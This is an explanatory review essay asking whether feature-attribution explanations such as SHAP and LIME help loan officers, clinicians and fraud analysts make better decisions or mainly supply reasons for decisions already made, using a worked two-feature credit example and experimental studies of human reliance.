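# Do feature-attribution explanations help people decide, or help them justify decisions already made?

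## What a feature attribution is and when a decision maker sees it

A feature attribution explains a single output of a predictive model by giving each input, or feature, a number for how far it raised or lowered that output. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 70%, the attribution shows how much of that figure comes from her income, how much from her repayment record, and so on. The best-known attributions are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* from a rule in game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it.

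Organisations show these numbers to staff who have the final say over a case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in fraud detection, credit and healthcare, in which a model produces a score and a person with limited time reviews it under regulatory constraints. That person has to make a decision and often has to justify it, and an attribution could help with either. A loan officer might see from the attribution that the score relies on an outdated record, and change his mind. He might also have already decided, and use it as a convenient list of reasons for the file. An outsider would find it hard to tell which happened, because the same factors end up in the file either way. Telling them apart requires knowing what the numbers measure and when the officer saw them.

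### One applicant, two features

A simple model might predict risk from only two inputs, an applicant's income and whether they have recently defaulted on a loan. Across all applicants, the average predicted risk is 0.20. One applicant has a low income and a recent default. Her predicted risk is 0.30 when the calculation includes only her income, 0.50 when it includes only the default, and 0.70 when it includes both. The loan officer sees the 0.70 score. The attribution has to account for the gap of 0.50 between that score and the average.

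Income's share of that gap depends on which of the two facts comes first. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after the default. The default adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second. Neither order is better justified, so the Shapley value averages the two.

| Order | Low income adds | Recent default adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Default first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
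| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the general rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To set one employee's share, take every possible group of colleagues, work out how much profit rises when she joins that group, and average the increases with suitable weights. For features in place of employees, the formula is

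$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, *S* is either empty or holds the one other feature, and the fraction is one half each time:

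$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30-0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70-0.50) = 0.15$$

$$\phi_{\text{default}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50-0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70-0.30) = 0.35$$

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.70 and 0.20. Low income alone raises the risk by 0.10, and a default alone raises it by 0.30. The remaining 0.10 arises only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them. Someone who reads "income: 0.15" can't tell that a third of that figure depends on the default.

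Lundberg and Lee defended the rule by showing that, among attributions that work by simple addition, only Shapley values have three properties. The first is the adding-up described above. The second is that an absent feature gets zero. The third, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. Calculating Shapley values can take a lot of computation. Two features make four possible groups, but twenty make over a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

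### The baseline

The 0.20 at the start of the calculation is the baseline, the reference output from which an attribution measures every contribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as answers to a contrastive question. In the credit case, the question would be why the model gave this applicant her score instead of the average one. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) goes further and argues that an attribution always contrasts a case with a chosen set of reference cases, and that a different set gives different numbers.

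In the credit example, suppose the bank compares the applicant only with people who have also defaulted recently, and whose average risk is 0.50. The gap is now 0.20. Low income explains all of it, and the default explains none, because everyone in the comparison has one. The model and the applicant haven't changed, and both charts are correct, but an officer would take the default for the main problem after seeing the first chart and low income after seeing the second.

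A model built for two inputs cannot run on one, so to calculate the risk "with income alone", the software has to replace the missing default record with something. It can insert a fixed value, or it can run the model with values drawn from many other applicants and average the results. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary a fixed value can be, using a simple model in which gender is one input and zero stands for "absent". A man's gender gets an attribution of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 from an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. SHAP has several competing versions because of choices like these, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that they can give very different results.

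### LIME and heatmaps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, a year before SHAP appeared. LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, with some features switched off, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original case most heavily. The weights in that sum are the attributions. They describe how the model behaves near this case, and they need not add up to the gap from a baseline. Fitted to the four risks in the credit example, a LIME-style model would give low income between 0.15 and 0.20 and the default between 0.35 and 0.40, depending on how strongly the fit favours close copies. At the upper end, each number is the drop in risk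 when that one feature is removed from the applicant's file, and the two add up to 0.60, which is more than the gap that SHAP attributions would have to add up to.

For images and text, the same numbers appear as colour. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels and can show only the patches that count towards a given label, with the rest in grey. Other heatmaps tint the whole picture according to how much each part contributes. In text, the colour highlights words. Ribeiro and colleagues show a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its most heavily weighted words include "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic, so a reader can see at once that something is wrong. A tinted region on an X-ray is harder to use because it shows where the output was sensitive to the image, but not what about that region mattered.

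### What appears on the screen

For models that work on tables of data, the usual display is a bar chart. The credit applicant's chart would have bars of 0.35 for the default and 0.15 for income, both pointing towards higher risk. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) includes a chart for a real loan model in which loan size accounts for a roughly 2.5% increase in one borrower's estimated probability of default.

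A waterfall chart puts the bars end to end. According to the *waterfall plot* page in the documentation for the SHAP software package, the chart starts at the bottom with the expected output, and each row moves the total up (in red) or down (in blue) until it reaches the prediction. For the credit applicant, it would run from 0.20 to 0.35 with income and from there to 0.70 with the default. The intermediate total of 0.35 is easy to mistake for the risk of someone with a low income and no other risk factor, which is 0.30. The units can also mislead, because for one common type of classifier the package by default plots log-odds, a rescaled form of probability on which zero means an even chance.

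Most real models have far more than two inputs, and the display leaves most of them out. The waterfall chart merges the smallest contributions into one row when there are more than ten. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues built a screen for fraud and credit reviewers, modelled on professional tools. Its bar chart shows only the four largest attributions, although the fraud data have 54 features. The score, its percentile and its place in the overall distribution are above the chart, and a separate panel shows the raw data of the case. Next to the bars are reason codes, which are short sentences that the software generates from the attributions, such as "Age value of 70 is high".

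Reason codes have a longer history in credit, where American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. To choose the reasons, the lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. This is again a choice of baseline, but the applicant sees neither the baseline nor the numbers in her attribution, only reasons such as "recent default" and "income".

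All of these displays explain a score, not the decision based on it. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose risk is above 0.40. Without the default, the applicant's risk would be 0.30 and she would get the loan, but without the low income it would be 0.50 and she would still be refused. Income has a visible bar on the chart but doesn't change the outcome on its own. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' main objection to using attributions to explain decisions is that a feature can weigh heavily in the prediction without changing the decision.

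### When the explanation arrives

A loan officer can see an explanation at four points, and what he can use it for depends on which. First, before he has judged anything, the system could list the factors that count for and against the applicant but withhold the score, so that he begins with the evidence. Second, and more commonly, the system shows him the score and the chart together when he opens the case. Third, he can study the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score and the chart. Fourth, he can see the explanation after he has decided, when he needs reasons for the file or for the letter to the applicant.

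Research on AI advice mostly deals with the middle two. *Do I Trust the AI?*, a 2026 paper on diagnosis with language models, finds three arrangements in clinical studies: the AI's answer comes before the physician's own judgement, after it, or when the physician asks for it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) divides workflows more simply into "AI-first" and "human-first". Both schemes cover how people reach a decision, so they leave out the write-up that follows. In lending, the write-up is a separate step with its own deadline. An American lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant, so the reasons can easily come after the decision.

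Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built an experiment around these differences in timing. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. One group worked without AI. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations at once, one of them with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A fourth group had to click a button to see the same material, a fifth waited 30 seconds for it, and a sixth had to choose first and could then revise. (The explanations gave estimates of carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour, so they resemble feature attributions without being SHAP values.)

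That design can compare one moment of delivery with another, but it cannot show what the explanations contributed, because the suggestion and the explanation always came together. To measure that contribution, a study needs a prediction-only condition, in which a comparison group sees the model's output without an explanation. Suppose loan officers judge 60 cases in 100 correctly by themselves and 75 with the model's score and an explanatory chart. If another group gets 75 right with the score alone, the chart has added nothing, and if that group gets 80 right, the chart has made decisions worse. A comparison with unaided officers would show the same 15-case improvement either way. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by including a no-explanation control and keeping the model's outputs constant across conditions.

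### Reliance

An overall accuracy figure still does not separate two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. For example, the officer refuses the loan because the score is 0.70, but the default in the file belongs to another person with the same name. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when the default is real and the applicant will not repay, but the officer approves the loan because the applicant made a good impression. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. An explanation that only makes people more compliant or more sceptical does not achieve this, because it reduces one mistake and increases the other.

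If a predicted default risk of 0.70 is accurate, three in ten applicants with that score will repay, and an officer who approves one of those three has not shown that the model was wrong about that applicant. Experimenters therefore use cases with a recorded outcome or a known correct answer, and count the advice as right if it matches and wrong if it doesn't.

Buçinca and colleagues sometimes use over-reliance in a narrower sense, for cases where a person follows wrong advice and would have chosen better alone. To apply this definition to an individual, we need to know what he would have chosen alone. A decide-first design provides this because the officer records "approve" or "refuse" before he sees the model's output, and may revise his decision afterwards. If he changes a correct approval to a mistaken refusal, the advice has misled him. If he had already written "refuse" and the model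 agrees, the explanation cannot have caused his first judgement, though it may have made him surer of it or stopped him from reconsidering.

The decide-first method has two weaknesses. It does not show whether the score or the explanation changed a person's mind, so the experiment also needs a group that sees the score without the explanation, with both groups deciding first. Deciding first can also change how people respond to the score and explanation. Buçinca and colleagues included it in their experiment to make people think harder, and an officer who has written down a decision may also be more inclined to defend it. Results from a decide-first experiment may not carry over to an office where the score is on the screen from the start.

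### Justification and rationalisation

A justification is a reason a person gives to show that a decision was right or permissible, whether or not that reason led to the decision. A loan officer who refuses an application, for example, may write "recent default" in the file because the bank's policy allows refusal on that ground. There is nothing improper in this, because institutions need to know that a decision was defensible, and a good justification shows that it was.

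Post-hoc rationalisation means explaining a decision with reasons that did not produce it. The officer does this if he refuses the applicant because he distrusts people in her line of work, then copies "recent default" from the chart as his reason. He may sincerely believe that the default was why he refused her, and the refusal may even have been correct, but his account of how he reached it is false.

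Attributions make this kind of error easy because they describe how the model reached its output, while the file is meant to record the officer's reasons. A chart can be faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what the model computed, and still give a false account of why he said no. Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons given for a scoring system's refusal must be factors that the system scored, while the reasons given for a refusal based on a person's judgement must be factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed.

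A decide-first record helps detect rationalisation, up to a point. If the officer wrote "refuse" before the chart appeared, the chart did not cause his first judgement. The default may still have caused it, since he could have read about it in the file.

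## Three views of what attributions do for decision makers

People who study and build explanations disagree about what attributions mostly do for decision makers. Some hold that attributions improve decisions (the decision view). Others hold that they mainly supply reasons for a choice already made (the rationalisation view). Still others argue that justifying decisions is part of the job, so an explanation that helps with it is useful even if it changes no decision (the justification view).

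### The decision view

A model can do well in testing by relying on something that correlates with the right answer only in the test data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate, and someone who compared its predictions with the raw records would be unlikely to find out why. An attribution would list "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction, which any doctor would recognize as absurd.

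A 2016 study tested whether people notice when an image classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to look for snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Ten trusted it, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

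The students saw the predictions alone before they saw the explanations, but the study had no separate group to measure the effect of a second look at the pictures without explanations. It also used only a bad model. Trust in that model fell, as it should have, but the results would look the same if explanations made people suspicious of every model.

In other experiments in the same paper, crowd workers chose between models and repaired them. The newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" got 94.0% of its test messages right, against 88.6% for a version trained on cleaned data. On web pages about the same two subjects, the original got 57.3% right and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier, but workers who compared explanations from both were good at picking the better one. Other workers struck out words that looked irrelevant.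 After three rounds of this, each with new workers, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes in total per classifier. Neither experiment included a group that worked without explanations.

Choosing or repairing a model is a different task from deciding on one person's loan. For individual predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues tested only simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and programmed the simulated user to discount those features whenever an explanation included them. This user separated sound from unsound predictions better with LIME than with rival methods. But it was programmed to distrust the right features, and it never misread an explanation. The three views disagree mainly about whether busy people know which features to distrust and use that knowledge.

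The case for giving attributions to real users is that these users often have information the model lacks. In the LIME paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu and about the patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which the explanation shows that the model treated as harmless some laboratory results that worry the clinician. From the score alone, she could tell that she disagreed with the model but not where. Similarly, a loan officer who sees that the default accounts for most of the applicant's score knows which record to check first.

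Attributions might also help people decide what to look at. A reviewer with a few minutes per case can't study all 54 features in the fraud data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* suggests that feature contributions may act as a safeguard by pointing to something the user left out of a first judgement but that strongly affected the model's output. In that study, 18 of the 23 professionals found the contributions easy to interpret, which is encouraging but doesn't measure their decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues apply the same idea to sets of cases too large to review one by one. Their software picks a few explanations that together cover the features that matter most often, and skips repetitive ones.

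Lundberg and Lee add teaching to the list. They say that interpreting a model's output creates "appropriate user trust", shows how to improve the model and helps people understand the process the model describes. A credit officer who reads hundreds of charts could learn that low income matters more after a default than without one. He should be careful with such lessons, because an explanation of a model has a causal meaning only if the model is causal, as Cinà and colleagues note.

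Lundberg and Lee's user studies tested only whether SHAP values match the way people divide credit. In one, 30 people were told about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 1, and the cough's is the same. Another 52 people divided $5 among three men whose winnings depended on the best score any of them got in a quiz. The men had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, which gives Shapley shares of $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods, which should make SHAP charts easier to accept and perhaps to read. But the participants already knew how each total was calculated and had no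 decision to make, so the studies can't show that anyone decides better with a chart.

One example in the LIME paper fits poorly with the rest. An image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues say the explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to adopt the classifier, but the explanation also gives someone who has to act on this one answer a good reason to believe something false.

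### The rationalisation view

The psychology behind the rationalisation view is much older than SHAP. Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) collected evidence that people look for and interpret information in ways that favour what they already believe. He distinguished this from a barrister deliberately building a one-sided case, because people showing confirmation bias do so unwittingly and think they are weighing the evidence.

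An attribution chart makes it easy to find support for a judgment already made. Suppose a chart shows a recent default and a low income raising an applicant's risk, and a long tenancy and a steady job lowering it. An officer who disliked the applicant from the first page of her file will find two bars that support his view, and so will a colleague who liked her. Each can dismiss the other two bars as minor or as a quirk of the model. Even if both are honest, they come away surer than before, each with a number to cite.

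In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others produce, and only secondarily to reach better conclusions alone. On this theory, people should be one-sided when looking for arguments, since they want to win, but fairly demanding when judging someone else's. They also argued that people drift towards whichever option is easiest to justify. If so, a chart can affect a decision by making one option easier to defend, without helping anyone judge which option is better. An officer with doubts about a score of 0.70 may refuse anyway, because the chart already has two bars supporting refusal, while he would have to write a paragraph to justify approval. The theory also allows a more hopeful use, in which a second officer with no stake in the refusal reads the chart and objects.

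Reviewers usually have to answer for what they decide, and that changes how they think. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political questions, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered confidentially. The others expected to explain and defend their views to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each question before taking a position, and the other half did so afterwards. Two coders rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing only one side and 3 means recognising at least two sides without connecting them.

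| When people wrote their thoughts | Answering in confidence | Expecting to face someone of unknown views |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| After taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 |

People who expected to face an unknown critic thought in more complex ways if they had not yet committed to a position, as they tried to anticipate objections, but thought more simply if they had. Those who had committed spent their effort on reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call "defensive bolstering". People who had taken a position confidentially thought no more simply than those who had taken none, so commitment alone did not produce the effect.

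The effects are modest, since every group averaged near the bottom of the scale, and the experiment could not measure accuracy because the questions had no right answers. Still, the loan officer's situation closely matches the experiment. He knows from the start that he will have to account for the decision, and if he sees the chart after he has made up his mind, he is like the group that defends. That is also a reason to be cautious about decide-first designs.

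The participants who knew their critic's politics instead moved towards the critic's views if they had time to think before taking a position, becoming more liberal for a liberal and more conservative for a conservative. An officer who knows that the bank's auditors like to see "recent default" in a file is in a similar position. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, makes a similar point about advertising agencies. Research staff tend to answer to people who like numbers, and creative staff to people who like empathy and personal judgement, so a demand for justification can make each group rely more on its usual way of deciding. Bar charts would presumably be more welcome as justification in research departments than in creative ones.

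In a later review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) concluded that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on a combination of conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". None of these studies involved a model or an attribution, so applying their findings to a SHAP chart is an inference, although a fairly natural one.

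### False reassurance in medicine

The best-known objection to explanations in medicine concerns a slightly different choice, whether to believe the model. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about an individual patient, current methods are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make the AI's decisions transparent or reduce bias as promised. They would rather developers tested a model thoroughly, on data both from where they built it and from elsewhere, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

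Clinicians often cannot tell whether an explanation for an individual patient is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues, who disagree with Ghassemi's conclusion, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a kidney. The doctor assumes that the model detected the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same patch. She has filled the gap with her own knowledge and trusts the output more than the heatmap justifies. Ghassemi worries that doctors may "over-trust" a system that looks transparent, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. Babic and colleagues made a related case against such explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term "ersatz understanding" for the user's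 false impression of understanding the model better.

Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a summary of one of her talks. The husky experiment is evidence for that use, so she and Ribeiro and colleagues are close to agreement on using explanations to find bad models. They disagree about using them to decide individual cases.

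Cinà and colleagues reply that her criticism applies mostly to images. Unlike a single pixel, an entry in a patient's record has meaning by itself, so a clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is plausible. They also respond to the objection that users fall for explanations that confirm their beliefs. Many researchers misuse p-values, they argue, but nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance testing. They recommend training and better design.

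The point about images is sound, and it matters here because fraud and credit models mostly use tabular data. But the clarity that lets an officer check "recent default" also makes the phrase easy to paste into a file, unlike a tinted patch on a scan. The comparison with p-values shows that a tool can be useful even if people misuse it, though it gives no reason to expect a hurried reviewer to use the chart well. The long record of misused p-values also gives little reassurance that training would prevent misuse.

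### The justification view

Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, start from the point that decision makers have to justify their decisions whether or not they use a computer. A doctor must explain a diagnosis, and an investigator may have to testify in court. In the business setting they had studied at IBM Research, experts had to defend their decisions to peers and superiors. If an AI system influenced a decision, that defence may have to include an account of how the system reached its output. The paper is a position paper with no experiment, so it supports the claim that people need to justify decisions but leaves open whether explanations help them do it.

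In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American military research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe the same need in companies. Managers can persuade executives to approve a simple statistical model and can justify its results to shareholders and regulators, but they can't do either with a deep neural network. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, but only if it follows from understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

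A justification can be useful even if it didn't change anyone's mind. A supervisor can compare the stated reason with the record and send the case back. A colleague who takes over the file can see the stated basis for the decision. An applicant can reply that the default cited as a reason isn't hers, and in lending she has a legal right to reasons anyway. Holders of the rationalisation view tend to treat the write-up as a by-product, but it is what matters most to these readers.

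Attributions may not be what helps people justify a decision, though. Ferreira and Monteiro describe work by Xie and colleagues, who built a system called CheXplain to help physicians who are not radiologists read chest X-rays. Xie and colleagues distinguish information about a system's inner workings, such as how it processes an image's pixels, from outside evidence that its result is right, such as the patient's history, how common the diagnosis is or how the image compares with others. They call only the outside evidence "justification", and found that physicians were often looking for it.

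CheXplain offers physicians some help with both deciding and justifying. It marks the areas of the X-ray the AI used and its findings there, and it shows contrasting images so that a physician can check whether she would also call abnormal what the system labels "definitely" abnormal. Physicians also ask the system a specific question, as they would ask a radiologist, usually based on a hypothesis they already hold. Ferreira and Monteiro see nothing wrong with this. If the answer confirms the hypothesis, the physician can use it to justify the next step in treatment. Someone who holds the rationalisation view would consider this use a problem.

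Under Xie and colleagues' distinction, a SHAP chart describes the model's inner workings. "Recent default: 0.35" shows how the model used the default. An auditor who asks whether the refusal was right will want the credit agency's record of the default, and perhaps the bank's figures on how often people with recent defaults fail to repay. The officer can use the chart to decide which documents to fetch, but it can't replace them. *To explain or not to explain?* similarly reports that some health professionals care more about getting information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it.

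The justification view also needs a limit, because otherwise any chart that made a bad decision look good would be acceptable. Ferreira and Monteiro supply part of that limit by insisting that decision makers be conscious of the AI's role in their decision. An officer who followed the score but writes as if he had weighed the default himself fails that condition, even if the default is real and would justify the refusal. For clinical work, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* asks that an explanation be "a communication function" and not "a decorative layer" over a prediction. The explanation should identify the supporting evidence, state the uncertainty and separate the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's recommendation, but a bar chart by itself does little of this.

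### One chart, several effects

All three views can be true of the same chart in the same office. Suppose that officers get 75 of 100 applications right when they see only the score, and that adding the chart changes five of their decisions, four from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They now get 78 right. In the other 95 cases the decision stays the same, but in 60 of them the officer copies a factor from the chart into the file. That factor had led the officer to the decision in 40 of those 60 cases, but not in the other 20.

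The decision view is right about the improvement in accuracy of three cases in 100, the justification view about the 40 files that now state a true reason more clearly, and the rationalisation view about the 20 files that state a false one. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report a success and miss the 20 false reasons, while an auditor who read only the files would find 60 tidy entries and be unable to tell which reasons were false.

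The proportions would depend on the office. An officer who is still undecided can use new information, while one who has made up his mind mostly needs support for his decision. Designs such as Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI" present evidence while the question is open, with the aim of reaching more people before they decide. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues also suggests that justifying and deciding can help each other. An uncommitted officer who expects a hard question from an auditor whose views he can't guess has a motive to look at the bars that count against his first impression.

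### What each view predicts

The views do make different predictions, provided that the study includes a prediction-only condition. The table gives each in a fairly pure form.

| Outcome | Decision view | Rationalisation view | Justification view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises, most of all where the person knows something the model does not | Changes little, and may fall | Need not change |
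| Acceptance of wrong advice | Falls, while acceptance of right advice holds steady or rises | Rises when the advice fits the person's first leaning or is easy to defend | Need not change |
| Confidence | Rises in right decisions and falls in wrong ones | Rises in both | Rises in the ability to defend the decision |
| Changes of mind | More frequent, and mostly from wrong to right | Rare once the person has committed to a choice | May be rare, which is no objection |
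| Truth of recorded reasons | High, because the person used the factors he cites | Low, because the record borrows factors that did not decide the case | The reasons hold up against the evidence, and the record is honest about the AI's part |

Some results would fit all three views. For example, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes research on sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated an AI as more useful, and as giving them more confidence, when its recommendation came with feature explanations. Confidence helps to distinguish between the views only if researchers record it separately for right and wrong decisions.

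Acceptance of wrong advice also needs careful interpretation, because the rationalisation view predicts that the same chart will have opposite effects on different people. An officer who leans towards refusal will use the chart to justify accepting a mistaken score of 0.70, while one who has already decided to approve will use the favourable bars to justify rejecting it, correctly. The chart may then seem to have no effect when results are averaged over both officers. To detect the effect, an experimenter has to know which way each person leaned before the advice arrived.

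If accuracy does not change, the decision view is doubtful, but the other two views remain possible, and only the last row of the table separates them. Testing that difference requires the researcher to check that the default is in the applicant's record and to find out whether the officer would have decided differently without the default.

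## Whether attributions make decisions more accurate

If the decision view is right, people who see a score with an attribution should get more cases right than people who see only the score. The most direct tests of this come from fraud review, where the reviewers are professionals, a model already scores their cases, and whether a charge was fraudulent usually becomes clear later, when the cardholder disputes it.

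### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three professional analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's system sends analysts only the payments with middling scores, and they accept or decline each one. They judged 1,300 such payments from November 2019. For the first 200, they saw only the payment details and history. They also saw the model's score for the next 200, and the score and an explanation for the last 900. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

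With the payment data alone, the analysts got 62.0% right. When they also saw the score, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve on a sample chosen so that half the payments were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%. Jesus and colleagues say that every explainer improved on the score alone, but the improvements were not statistically significant. They had planned their samples to detect differences of 15 points, and the differences they found were between 5 and 9 points.

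The unusual sample probably explains some of the poor results. Normally only about 15% of the payments these analysts review are fraudulent, so they are used to approving most of them. When they could see the score, they approved more than three quarters of the payments and caught only a quarter of the frauds. The analysts also saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the recovery.

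In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2021 experiment with the same analysts and retailer but made it more like the real job. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments in each condition. They also added two fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address. They describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, which the 2021 paper does not claim.

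The researchers also changed the measure of success, because some mistakes cost the retailer more than others. Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders of $100 each, eight legitimate and two fraudulent. The researchers valued approving a legitimate order at $400, including the customer's future purchases. Blocking one loses only $80, since the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent order loses $300. Perfect decisions would bring in $3,200, so approving one fraudulent order loses 9.4% of the possible revenue and blocking one legitimate order loses 2.5%.

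Plain accuracy would be misleading here. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were of similar size, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per case, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 |
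|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
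| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2024 the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although it barely changed the revenue lost. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per payment. The results for the fake explanations are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the content of an attribution helps people decide. If it did, replacing it with random content should have made the analysts' decisions somewhat worse, but they did about as well with either.

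The analysts could tell the real explanations from the fake ones, though. According to the longer 2022 version of the paper, they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. With the fake explanations, confidence stayed near the score-only level, and the analysts rated the information they were given much lower.

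The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop amounts to seven or eight payments and was not significant. It was just as large with random features and larger with irrelevant ones, so the content of the explanations is unlikely to be the cause. A possible cause is that the analysts declined fewer payments as the experiment went on.

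With 500 payments per condition, the experiment could also miss a real difference in accuracy of up to about five points. A gain of three correct decisions per 100, as in the earlier loan-office example, would be too small to detect. The conditions ran in a fixed order, with SHAP the first of the explanations and the fake ones last, so some of the slowness with SHAP may have come from unfamiliarity. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions, whereas they get feedback at work and can learn from it.

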